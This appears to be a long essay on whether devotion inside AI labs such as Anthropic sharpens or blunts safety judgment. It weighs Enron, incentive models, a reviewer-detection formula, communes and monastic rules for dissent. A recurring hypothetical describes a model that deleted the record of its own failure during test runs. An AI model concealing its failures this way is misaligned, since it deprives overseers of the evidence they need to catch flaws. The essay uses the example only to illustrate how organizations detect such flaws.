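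Zarkesh also belongs to a small, self-selected group, since few people leave Anthropic and those who do are more likely than their colleagues to have been unhappy with its direction. People who give up a job for a reason want that reason to be good, so his theory of motivated reasoning applies to him too. He writes that his conversations after leaving strengthened the reservations that had led him to go. Leaving can also bring an audience. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post announcing his resignation drew 159 million views. Still, Zarkesh praises the company's research, its work on regulation and its sacrifices for safety, and he calls the decisions he criticizes difficult.

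### Techniques that cults and companies share

Zarkesh also tries to explain why he had not seen all this sooner. Biases become very hard to recognize, he writes, among intelligent, well-intentioned people who share them, and he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. Scholars of management have a more general account of how such agreement forms. In *Corporations, Culture, and Commitment* (1989), Charles O’Reilly compared cults, religious organizations and companies with strong cultures, and found the same four techniques in them:

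- **Participation.** Members make a series of small choices, each of which commits them a little further.
- **Symbolic action by managers.** Leaders help employees interpret why they are working.
- **Consistent cues from colleagues.** What coworkers do and approve of directs a newcomer's attention and shapes attitudes.
- **Rewards.** The organization relies heavily on recognition and approval.

In their 1996 chapter *Culture as Social Control*, O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman argue that a company can control its staff with rules and supervisors, or it can lead them to share expectations and so control themselves and each other. Chatman and Cha (2003), in *Leading by Leveraging Culture*, call these expectations norms, which they distinguish from rules and define as shared standards for judging whether behavior is appropriate. Weick's shared premises work in much the same way. He valued them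 because they let staff respond quickly to danger, while the critics worry that employees can follow a norm without noticing that it controls them.

Anthropic's practices fit the scheme fairly well. The culture interview and the letters to rejected employers are small, voluntary steps that each make the next step easier, and staff hear what the work is for at the Vision Quests.

But a hospital could use all four techniques to get surgeons to wash their hands. The comparison with cults is about how people come to hold a belief, not whether the belief is true. It does suggest that employees' confidence is poor evidence for their beliefs, because the same techniques would have made them confident of something else. Chatman and colleagues (2014) also cite research by Jesper Sørensen suggesting that companies with strong cultures gain their advantage in stable environments, and the AI industry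 is not stable.

Hiring strengthens the agreement before any of these techniques take effect. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of publicly saying the words that attract effective altruists and rationalists, a related community concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk, much as OpenAI once attracted talented people with its nonprofit structure. Someone who thinks the premises are wrong is then unlikely to be there when colleagues discuss them.

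Hiring for belief does no harm when the belief is sound. A hospital loses nothing by employing only doctors who accept the germ theory of disease. Doctors everywhere test that theory constantly, and a hospital that ignored it would soon see infected patients. The belief that Anthropic would stop at the right moment has had no comparable test, nor has the belief that its rivals would not. A lab has good reason to hire people who think AI is dangerous, but less reason to hire those who already think the lab is the solution.

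### What a doubter stands to lose

An engineer who decides that their employer makes a bad product has a disappointing job, but a devoted employee may also have to think less of themselves and their friends. Zarkesh writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He became less cynical about other people as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. This made him less comfortable with his own actions, and the possibility that his work was harmful became harder to dismiss.

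The money is also hard to ignore, since the average employee's stake is worth tens of millions of dollars. Vendrov, in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him at the company when it was much smaller. Pledges to give the money away only partly remove the temptation. d'Ancona reports that employees have promised 50 percent of their equity, and that the total for good causes, including contributions from the founders and the company, would be $390 billion at the price when trading opened. An employee who doesn't care about luxury may still hesitate to support a delay that could cost a favorite charity millions, and this altruistic interest in the share price is easier to justify to oneself than a selfish one.

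Great wealth can also make people braver. An employee who has sold even a small part of a very large equity stake never needs another salary and can risk annoying a manager. Some staff plan for this independence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith planned to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave or see the equity lose value, though he recognized that his incentives might still be distorted. Most objections also don't require anyone to leave. Someone who asks for two more weeks of tests keeps their friends, their stock and their sense of purpose. An employee risks far more only when objecting to the company's whole direction, and research on groupthink and dissent is mixed on whether committed members are then more likely to speak up or keep quiet.

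### Which questions stay open

Amodei encourages debate about means, but critics reply that a lab can debate means well while nobody asks whether it should be doing the work at all. An engineer might win an argument about how to test a model and never ask whether to train it. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was once unsure whether to do capabilities research, though doing it later became a settled premise. He tells his former colleagues that Anthropic will have to question some of the beliefs that got it here. Samin more bluntly tells them to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and to ask whether the company's actions fit the goals they think it has.

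Zarkesh also urges his former colleagues to talk to people outside the company, as he did after leaving. This is sensible advice for people who share a blind spot, and following it takes little effort, although secrecy rules limit what employees can discuss.

A lab that reopened the question of its own existence every week would get little safety work done. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose responsibilities include finding places where the company may be making a safety mistake. Its recent decisions count against the critics too. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training a new model) and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Delaying a run puts a company's lead at risk, and he had found it hard to get decisions like that made there. But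 Amodei, the chief executive, announced the slowdown. It shows that he can question the company's pace, but not whether a junior researcher could have done so successfully.

### Enron

The energy company Enron is the critics' standard example of devotion hiding risk. Shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001, it was the seventh-largest company in the United States by some measures of turnover. It had concealed debts and misstated its earnings. In *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron*, Tourish and Vatcha (2005) used former employees' accounts to examine how far the company resembled a cult.

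Enron applicants who got past a first interview came to Houston for a "Super Saturday", where they faced eight interviewers in succession with one ten-minute break. Tourish and Vatcha suggest that candidates who pretended to believe to get the job could end up convincing themselves. Those who joined often heard that they were the best and brightest in the world, regarded weeks of up to 80 hours as normal and could earn huge bonuses. In 1997 an advertising agency hired to develop a new vision for the company concluded that Enron was a company of "believers". Employees had intense faith in their leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, and thought they were doing good by opening new markets.

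Enron also had a committee grade every employee twice a year. The bottom 15 percent had until the next review to improve, though most left before then. Staff called the system "rank and yank". Managers could use it to reward loyalty, and anyone who questioned the accounts risked losing a bonus or being moved to another job. One former senior manager described an unwritten rule of "no bad news".

Sherron Watkins, a senior employee who worked with the chief financial officer, realized that the company's losses would come to light and took her concerns to Lay. Other senior executives did not support her, and within days Lay asked the company's lawyers whether there were grounds to fire her. Tourish and Vatcha count this private approach to the chief executive among the most notable recorded acts of resistance at Enron, and it achieved almost nothing. At least one well-placed person had noticed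 the danger and reported it, but the people with the power to act refused to.

Enron is an imperfect example for the critics' case. Its staff were devoted to winning and getting rich, and nobody had hired them to look for danger. Fear of losing a bonus can explain much of their silence, even without devotion. Tourish and Vatcha concede that the story is too complex for a single explanation. They also started with a list of cult traits and looked for matches, which makes it easy to find significance in details such as the traders' identical blue shirts. Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic is different, since he describes well-meaning colleagues whose agreement made his own bias hard to see.

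Tourish, Collinson and Barker (2009) treat Enron and the space shuttle Challenger disaster as cases where excessive conformity had dangerous consequences. They call the decisions that Morton Thiokol, the shuttle's booster manufacturer, made before the disaster tragically flawed. The political scientist Scott Sagan has likewise argued that loyalty and secrecy can hide mistakes in organizations that handle nuclear weapons.

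The Enron story applies best to an AI lab in what it shows about trust. Tourish and Vatcha cite the false consensus effect, in which honest people assume that others share their motives, to explain why Enron's employees believed Lay was following normal accounting rules. The company had a 64-page code of ethics, and Lay sent staff a memo about its reputation for honesty less than 18 months before the bankruptcy. The faith in colleagues' motives that Amodei praises at Anthropic could have a similar effect. The researcher with three odd test runs may be less likely to check when a colleague she admires says the problem is only faulty test software.

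## The case that structure or money matters more, and where the views part

The air traffic control organizations Weick described and Enron both taught newcomers strong shared beliefs, but air traffic control is known for its safety and Enron for its collapse. The conditional view is that the effect of devotion depends on what people revere and on what happens to those who object. The incentive view is that devotion mattered little in either case. Most of Enron's staff didn't question the accounts because they could lose a bonus for doing so. On this view, competition, equity and law also drive safety decisions at AI labs, and the talks and ceremonies have little effect on them.

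### What the group reveres

Suppose two labs each hold an all-hands meeting twice a month. The first lab's meeting opens with an engineer describing a suspected fault in a model, even if it turned out to be nothing. The second lab's meeting opens with revenue figures and a tribute to the founder's foresight. Both meetings may leave staff feeling closer. But a new researcher at the first lab learns that her colleagues admire people who find faults, so if she later finds three test runs in which a model deleted the record of its own failure, she has a reason to report them. At the second lab, she would learn that the founder is usually right, which gives her a reason to assume that someone senior has already thought about the problem. A study that only compared labs with rituals to labs without them might find no effect, because the effects of the two kinds of ritual would cancel out.

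Safety engineers already classify organizations in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, borrows their scale, which runs from "pathological" cultures of blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones, to "generative" ones. It recommends that auditors ask whether the company has a safety policy and whether people look for hidden faults before they cause an incident. A fervently devoted lab could be at either end of this scale.

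Defenders of the conditional view also want objectors to be safe and their objections to affect decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, describes culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organization has decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. Similarly, a lab's culture may let a researcher hold up a launch for an evening, but the launch will still be on hold a week later only if executives are prepared to lose sales. Legal protections and outside auditors might make objecting safer. The normative conflict model, a psychological theory of when committed members dissent, gives another reason to expect that devotion can either sharpen or distort safety judgment.

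Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell what a group reveres. In *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Manthorpe writes that the company's staff seem afraid of sounding too positive. After an interview about AI misleading people, the Anthropic researcher Miles McCain mentioned that one of his former professors expected AI to greatly improve the quality of advice. When Manthorpe told him he should have said so on the record, McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way."

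We can infer little from Anthropic's gloomy public statements about how colleagues would respond to an employee who thinks the company should not have trained its latest model. The statements look like the reverence for bad news that the conditional view recommends, but bad news about AI in general supports Anthropic's reason for existing. The employee's objection would threaten that reason because it calls the company's own judgment into question.

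The conditional view's main weakness is that it is easy to make true by definition. If a devoted group catches a flaw, one can say it revered the right thing, and if it misses the flaw, the wrong thing. Enron's long code of ethics might have persuaded an observer in 2000 that the company revered integrity. To test the view, someone has to classify the labs by what they revere before knowing how their decisions turn out.

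The available measures are crude. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and 8 scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. Microsoft scored 75 percent on its channels for reporting concerns, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. But these grades measure what companies have put in writing. xAI got 50 percent on one item partly for saying that it might survey its employees. It would be more informative to know whether people who delayed a launch over a false alarm were later promoted as often as their colleagues, but an outsider would need a lab's personnel records to find out.

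### What money and law reward

The incentive view starts with the harm an AI lab's mistakes can do to people who never bought its product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, because companies that don't bear the full cost of harm may invest too little in preventing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three odd test runs imply a 1 percent chance of an accident costing society $100 billion, and that a two-week delay would prevent it but cost the lab $200 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should want the delay. But if the lab would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting would save it an expected $100 million, less than the delay costs. If the courts made it pay for 30 percent, waiting would save it an expected $300 million, and its executives would have a financial reason to wait regardless of what they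 heard at the last all-hands meeting.

Competition discourages labs from waiting, since a lab that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews some of the decades of economic research on such races, including a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities from each other.

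People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe option that gave them a chance to catch up. Their choices depended on the opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone could not explain the pattern. This suggests that a cautious person might take more risks simply because a rival has pulled ahead. But the race was an idealized game, so it can't show whether someone who fears a real catastrophe would give in to the same pressure.

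Supporters of the incentive view can also compare Amodei's listing-day promise to take as long as safety requires with the company's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. He also found that the plan centered on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Investors now price that plan every day. According to Nolan, the company's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by late November. If the promise to wait conflicts with the plan, supporters of the incentive view expect Anthropic to follow the plan. Its decision to delay its next frontier pretraining run is some evidence against that prediction.

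The incentive view predicts that labs will be as safe as is profitable, which doesn't imply that they are always reckless. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that companies have some profit motive to build safe AI if customers demand it or the companies fear costly regulation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) denies that competition always reduces safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A bank, for example, won't want to pay for a model that hides its mistakes.

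### Costly choices that money doesn't easily explain

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main counterexample. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court, and its prospectus warned investors that the conflict could seriously harm its reputation and drive customers away. Manthorpe cites the refusal as a sign of how strong Amodei's beliefs are, and thinks Anthropic is a mission that required building a company.

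An earlier case comes from Amodei's time at OpenAI. According to ifeng, his safety team worried before training began on the language model GPT-3 that it might reach AGI, and this held up Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI for months. The fear was mistaken, but people acted on it even though doing so delayed their employer's funding.

Supporters of the incentive view can reply that a reputation for principle attracts customers and talented recruits, so the refusal may have been good business in the long run. That may be true, but if every expensive decision counts as clever marketing, no decision could count as evidence against the view. The Pentagon case also shows only that a chief executive refused a use of his product. A researcher who asks him to delay a product because of three odd test runs might get a different answer.

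Incentives also work partly through beliefs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms' behavior depends on how high the risk is. Real executives have to estimate that risk, and a chief executive who talks to the whole staff about catastrophe twice a month can influence everyone's estimates. A lab where people put the danger at 20 percent may therefore respond to the same competitor differently from one where people put it at 1 percent. So the talks probably affect what the lab does, though this doesn't show that they make the estimates more accurate.

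### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith weighed these pressures in his own case. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, he left for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. He published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on November 3, 2025, shortly before he started. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in such a disaster. He still thought the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

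Carlsmith worried that a lab could be an echo chamber and that people readily absorb the views around them. He had published many of his core views about AI, which would make any later change easier to see, and he planned to stay in touch with people who held different ones. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. But he refused to rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn something. He had heard complaints, which he couldn't assess from outside, of groupthink at Anthropic and of overconfidence about how far it would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives.

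A reader asked why someone whose work might bear on whether a model was safe would accept equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, because a decision in favor of safety could cost employees money, and a decision to leave the race could cost them a great deal. Refusing the equity would remove much of this conflict, but an employee paid only in cash might still keep quiet to protect a salary. He accepted the equity for now and planned to keep thinking about it. He wanted money to give away, but also for his own freedom and to help his family.

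An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought the equity was the wrong thing to worry about. The employee had pledged half of theirs to charity and expected colleagues to give much larger sums to similar causes, so giving up their own shares would remove only about 1 percent of their altruistic interest in the company's success. They thought social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more, and that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect. Another reader objected that people can't observe everything that influences them, so not noticing a financial bias is poor evidence of not having one. The objection is right, and it applies equally to the employee's confidence that social pressure matters more.

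Carlsmith was more pessimistic about the company than about the people in it. He was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on its doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He thought it might someday need to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would, given the "commercial and institutional momentum" to continue. So he could believe in his future colleagues' good intentions and still accept much of the incentive view. But he wrote this before his first day, so it is evidence of how a careful person expected the pressures to work, not of how they affected him.

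### A model of the disagreement

A simple model helps to separate the points on which these views differ. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any lab. The chance that a lab catches a flaw and acts on it is:

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − a × s)ⁿ] × r

- *a* is the chance that one reviewer notices the flaw.
- *s* is the chance that a reviewer who notices it speaks up.
- *n* is the number of reviewers.
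- *b* is the chance that a shared blind spot hides the flaw from all of them.
- *r* is the chance that leaders act once someone has spoken.

Suppose a lab has ten reviewers, no blind spot, and leaders who always act (r = 1). If each reviewer has a 0.2 chance of noticing the flaw and a 0.8 chance of then speaking, each has a 0.16 chance of raising it. The chance that none of the ten raises it is 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.17, so the lab has about a 0.83 chance of catching it. The table shows how devotion could change this.

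| Effect of devotion | a | s | b | Chance of catching the flaw and acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Reviewers look harder | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.94 |
| They look harder but speak half as often | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| They look harder but may share a blind spot | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Devotion can therefore make a lab less safe even while it makes every reviewer more alert. If it raises a to 0.3, the lab still gains as long as s stays above about 0.53 with b unchanged, or b stays below about 0.12 with s unchanged. Adding reviewers helps much more with silence than with a blind spot. Doubling their number to 20 raises the 0.72 in the third row to 0.92, but it raises the 0.70 in the last row only to 0.75, and adding more would not raise it further.

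Defenders of intense cultures expect devotion to raise both a and s. Critics such as Zarkesh worry mostly about b, and also about s when they object to the company's whole direction. On the conditional view, devotion can raise or lower a and s, depending on what the group reveres and how it treats objectors. Supporters of the incentive view think r, the share of warnings that leaders act on, matters most. If r is 0.5, the starting result falls from 0.83 to 0.41. From there, raising a from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the result to 0.47, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 brings it to 0.50.

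The model's most important assumption is that reviewers are independent of one another apart from b. In a real lab, they read the same test reports and are influenced by colleagues they respect. If all ten copied one another, the starting result would be 0.16 instead of 0.83. The model also gives every reviewer the same a and s, and treats one warning from a junior researcher as having the same effect as eight from senior staff. It leaves out the harm caused by false alarms, so it rates a lab too highly if people there object to everything. It also treats the quantities as separate, although a researcher who sees leaders ignore several warnings (a low r) will probably stop giving them (a lower s).

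The value of r may also depend on what leaders think a delay would achieve. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in an interview quoted in the discussion of Carlsmith's post that he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In the gray area, where nobody is sure, he would ask whether announcing that the company was stopping would lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or whether those companies would laugh and keep racing. The three odd test runs are in that gray area. By this standard, whether leaders act on a flaw in their own model depends partly on how they expect rivals to respond.

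Formal power also matters, and at Anthropic it is connected to devotion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. A company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and other employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees devoted to Amodei could help him remove a check on his decisions, though those devoted to the mission might refuse.

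Which view is right depends on facts outside the model. One is whether ritual makes people more likely to notice a flaw, and so changes a. Another is whether commitment to a group changes s, the chance that a member who has noticed something speaks up, or raises b by giving everyone the same false assumption. The last is what determines r, the chance that leaders act on a warning when acting is expensive.

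## What communes and religious orders show about commitment and correction

The oldest AI labs are less than two decades old, too young to show what lasting devotion does to a group. Communes and religious orders have much longer records. Researchers have mostly studied how long these groups lasted and how well their members cooperated. There is less evidence on how they handled mistakes, and most of it comes from individual cases.

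### Which communes lasted

Kanter (1968) began this line of research in *Commitment and Social Organization* by comparing 30 nineteenth-century American communities. She called a community successful if it lasted at least 25 years, roughly a generation. The nine that did had generally used more commitment mechanisms, such as sacrifice and communion, than the 21 that failed. But all nine were religious, so it is hard to separate the effect of the mechanisms from the effect of faith.

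Religious communes also lasted longer in larger samples. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reviews this work, including a 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 communes active between 1776 and 1900. In that study, 63 percent of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge explained the difference by arguing that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if they don't get it, while members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death and can't check during their lives whether it will come.

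Another explanation is that religious communes asked more of their members and so drove away people who wanted only free food and lodging. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this costly signaling theory on 83 nineteenth-century communes by counting the demands each one made, such as giving up alcohol, wearing plain clothing or limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but extra demands made no clear difference among secular communes. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) found a similar result among 11 present-day secular groups, including four college fraternities that imposed high costs. The costs did not explain how much members trusted one another.

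These results suggest that a pledge to give away equity may not bind the staff of an AI lab, since a lab is a secular organization. But its mission has something in common with the religious promise Stark and Bainbridge described. An employee who believes that her lab makes the AI race less dangerous can't compare the world with one in which the lab never existed, so she can keep believing this despite a great deal of bad news. That may help the lab keep its staff, but her belief should respond to evidence.

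### Doubts about the commune studies

Bader and his colleagues suspected that other factors explained why religious communes seemed to last longer than non-religious ones. They took communes from a 1995 directory and used newsletters, phone listings and letters to find out whether they had survived to 2000, getting answers for 454. Of the religious communes, 86 percent had survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. Once the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership, leadership, shared income and several other factors, religion no longer had a significant direct effect. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. Joining fees, shared income and frequent communal meals made no significant difference.

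This is a useful correction, but it doesn't show that religion had no effect. The estimate still gave religious communes about 1.5 times the odds of surviving, but missing data left only 233 communes in the final analysis, too few to distinguish that advantage from chance. Controlling for age may also hide part of the effect. If faith helps a commune survive its difficult first years, religious communes will tend to be older, and some of faith's effect will be counted as an effect of age. The religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average.

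Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, object to survival as a measure of success. A commune founded to live with less electricity might succeed in five years and close, while another might last 50 years and never do what its founders intended. They asked representatives of existing communities to rate their community's decision-making on 13 criteria, such as whether it was fair, involved everyone or left some people out. In the 215 usable responses, the number of commitment mechanisms had no relationship with satisfaction. Communities with no leader, where members had a functionally equal say in decisions, scored about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale.

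The result fits the idea that structure matters more than devotion, but it is less surprising than it looks, because the structure of decision-making was the best predictor of reported satisfaction with decision-making. Each community's answers usually came from one person, who may have wanted it to look good, and the full model explained only 11 percent of the variation. Members can also be satisfied with how they reached a bad decision, such as a unanimous vote to drink from a contaminated well.

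### Survival, cooperation and good judgment

The Harmony Society shows that a community can last even when its most important belief is wrong. George Rapp and his followers founded it in Pennsylvania in 1805, shared their property, gave up sex and expected Christ to return within their lifetimes. He did not, yet the society became rich from manufacturing and lasted for a century. It is one of the nine communities that passed Kanter's test. The society could survive its mistake because the mistake didn't stop members from making good cloth and whiskey.

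Cooperation is also different from judgment. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, studied cooperation on Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements that traditionally share their income. They gave pairs of anonymous members a common pot of money. Each member decided how much to take, knowing that whatever they left would grow and be divided between them. Religious men who attended synagogue every day cooperated more than anyone else. Religious men who attended less often cooperated no more than religious women, whom Orthodox Judaism doesn't require to join daily public prayer. This difference within the same communities makes it more plausible that the ritual itself mattered, though cooperative men may simply go to synagogue more.

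A player in this game only has to trust his partner, not notice an unexpected danger or tell his partner something unwelcome. People who restrain themselves for the good of the group could be excellent at dividing up safety work and still be reluctant to say that the work was pointless.

Survival is still relevant to an AI lab, because a safety team needs people who remember what went wrong before. Suppose a near miss teaches ten researchers to distrust a certain kind of test. If 30 percent of them leave each year, three or four will remain after three years. If 10 percent leave each year, about seven will. Devotion can preserve this knowledge by keeping people in their jobs. But it can preserve a mistaken strategy just as well, and an organization that stays together has longer to do damage with that strategy than one that falls apart.

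### Oneida's mutual criticism

Some devoted groups tried to correct their mistakes by making criticism part of communal life. The best-known example is the Oneida Community, which the preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded in central New York in 1848. Its members, about 300 at the peak, believed people could become free of sin on earth. They shared property and practiced "complex marriage", in which every man was the husband of every woman. They considered it selfish for a couple to want only each other.

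In a session of mutual criticism, one member sat in silence while a committee, or sometimes the whole community, described that person's faults. The journalist Charles Nordhoff described one he watched in his 1875 book *The Communistic Societies of the United States*. About 15 people took turns finding fault with a young man called Charles, who grew pale and began to sweat. Near the end, Noyes said that Charles had become too attached to a woman who was expecting his child, and praised him for stepping aside so that another man could take his place.

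The practice was good at bringing private behavior into the open. Colleagues who criticize each other's work once a month may well catch problems that politeness would hide. But in Nordhoff's account, Charles's critics used it to judge him against the doctrine of complex marriage, and nobody took his unhappiness as a reason to question the doctrine.

Noyes was largely exempt from criticism. Historians often say the community never criticized him, though some accounts from the time say it did, less often and less severely than it criticized others. He also decided which members were spiritually advanced enough to guide the rest. By the late 1870s, some members resented his control over their sexual lives, and outside clergymen were campaigning to have the community prosecuted. Noyes fled to Canada in June 1879, fearing arrest. Two months later the community gave up complex marriage on his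 advice, and in 1881 it became a joint-stock company. Thousands of hours of criticism had not given members a way to change the community's central practice while Noyes was there to defend it.

### Synanon's Game

Synanon seemed to have solved this problem. Charles Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, founded it in California in 1958 as a residential program for people addicted to drugs. Its central ritual was the Game, in which around a dozen people sat in a circle and attacked one another's conduct. Players could shout, swear, exaggerate and lie, but not use or threaten violence. A newcomer could attack a manager, and by the rules anyone could attack Dederich. Outside the Game, members had to be polite and do as they were told.

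Many early visitors admired the Game, and some people with no addiction joined Synanon to play it. Even the newest member could swear at the founder, Dederich, during the Game, but members had no power to overrule him, and he controlled their housing, work and status. As he introduced harsher policies, members used the Game to wear down people who resisted. In 1977 he decided that the men should have vasectomies, and later that couples should separate and take new partners. Most went along, and many who refused left.

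Dederich also dropped Synanon's ban on violence. Members beat people they regarded as enemies, including a former member. In October 1978, two Synanon men put a rattlesnake with its rattle removed into the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a case against the organization. The snake bit him, and he survived. Dederich pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder. Much of the exposure came from outside Synanon, including from the Point Reyes Light, a small California newspaper that won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on the organization.

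Both organizations would have passed Kanter's test, since Oneida's communal life lasted almost 33 years and Synanon existed until 1991. They also show that people can criticize each other very harshly without making their leader accountable. If everyone returns to work under the same orders after a criticism session, the session may even make those orders easier to bear.

### Benedictine and Jesuit rules for disagreement

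Benedict of Nursia, a sixth-century Italian abbot, wrote a rule for monks that gives the abbot great authority but also tells him to ask for advice. Under chapter 3, whenever the monastery has important business, the abbot must call together the whole community, explain the matter and hear what the brothers think. Benedict says everyone should be included because God often reveals the better course to the younger. For minor matters, the abbot need consult only the senior monks.

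The monks must give their opinions humbly and not defend them stubbornly. The abbot then decides, and everyone obeys. Chapter 3 therefore makes a leader more likely to hear about a problem but doesn't oblige him to act on it. It helps a leader who wants to decide well but doesn't know what a junior member has seen. The researcher with three odd test runs would get a hearing under this rule, even if no manager thought her result worth mentioning. The rule offers much less protection against a leader who has heard about the problem and doesn't care.

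Benedict added two safeguards that rely on outsiders. In chapter 61, he tells the abbot to consider reasonable criticism from a visiting monk, since God may have sent the visitor for that purpose. Consulting more brothers would not help if the whole community agreed to elect an abbot who would tolerate its vices, so in chapter 64 he requires the local bishop, neighboring abbots or other Christians in the area to prevent the appointment.

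The Jesuits, founded by Ignatius of Loyola in the sixteenth century, have a reputation for even stricter obedience. Ignatius wrote that a Jesuit should let his superior direct him as if he were a lifeless body. But he also allowed what Jesuits call representation. A man who thinks an order is mistaken should pray about it, try to set aside his personal preferences and then explain his objection to the superior. If the superior still disagrees, the man should obey unless obeying would be a sin.

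Representation lets a committed member object respectably by presenting the objection as part of obedience. It also makes him examine his motives first, which may remove some petty complaints. But that self-examination could also lead someone as self-critical as Vendrov was at Anthropic to suppress a vague but correct concern. The superior who gave the order is also usually the one who decides what to do about the objection.

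The Jesuit constitutions give the order's highest official, the superior general, an admonitor whose duty is to tell him about faults he sees in him. They also allow a general congregation to remove a general for grave misconduct. The admonitor doesn't need unusual courage to raise an uncomfortable subject, because staying silent would be failing to do his job. But these provisions are not an invitation for Jesuits to argue that the order should not exist or that its faith is mistaken.

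### How Benedictine abbeys lasted

These are written rules, and monks could have ignored them. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) looks at what became of the abbeys, using data on all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. Including the failures avoids the mistake of studying only the famous abbeys that are still open. The study ignores the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and counts an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two institutions. On this basis, the abbeys lasted an average of 463 years.

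| What happened to the abbeys | Share |
|---|---|
| Never closed | 17% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |
| Closed by outside forces such as the Reformation, secularization, revolt or plague | 53% |
| Failed through mismanagement | 13% |
| Failed through loss of control, including hostile takeover | 7% |
| Became collegiate churches, where members could own property | 6% |

Only about a quarter of the abbeys ended because of their own failures (the last three rows). The researchers credit how the abbeys governed themselves. A candidate lives in the monastery for a few months, spends a year as a novice and takes temporary vows for three more years before the full members decide whether to admit him for life. Those members elect the abbot, and some abbeys now limit him to 12 years in office. The monks also vote on other important business, such as expanding the monastery.

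Every four or five years, the congregation, a regional association of abbeys, sends visitors to inspect each house. They look at the accounts, relations between the monks and their superiors, and any abuse of authority. The monks' own votes can't correct a fault that most of them share. Rost and her colleagues think the outside visit is needed for cases where the abbot and the monks have joined in enriching themselves, or have all stopped caring about the monastery's finances.

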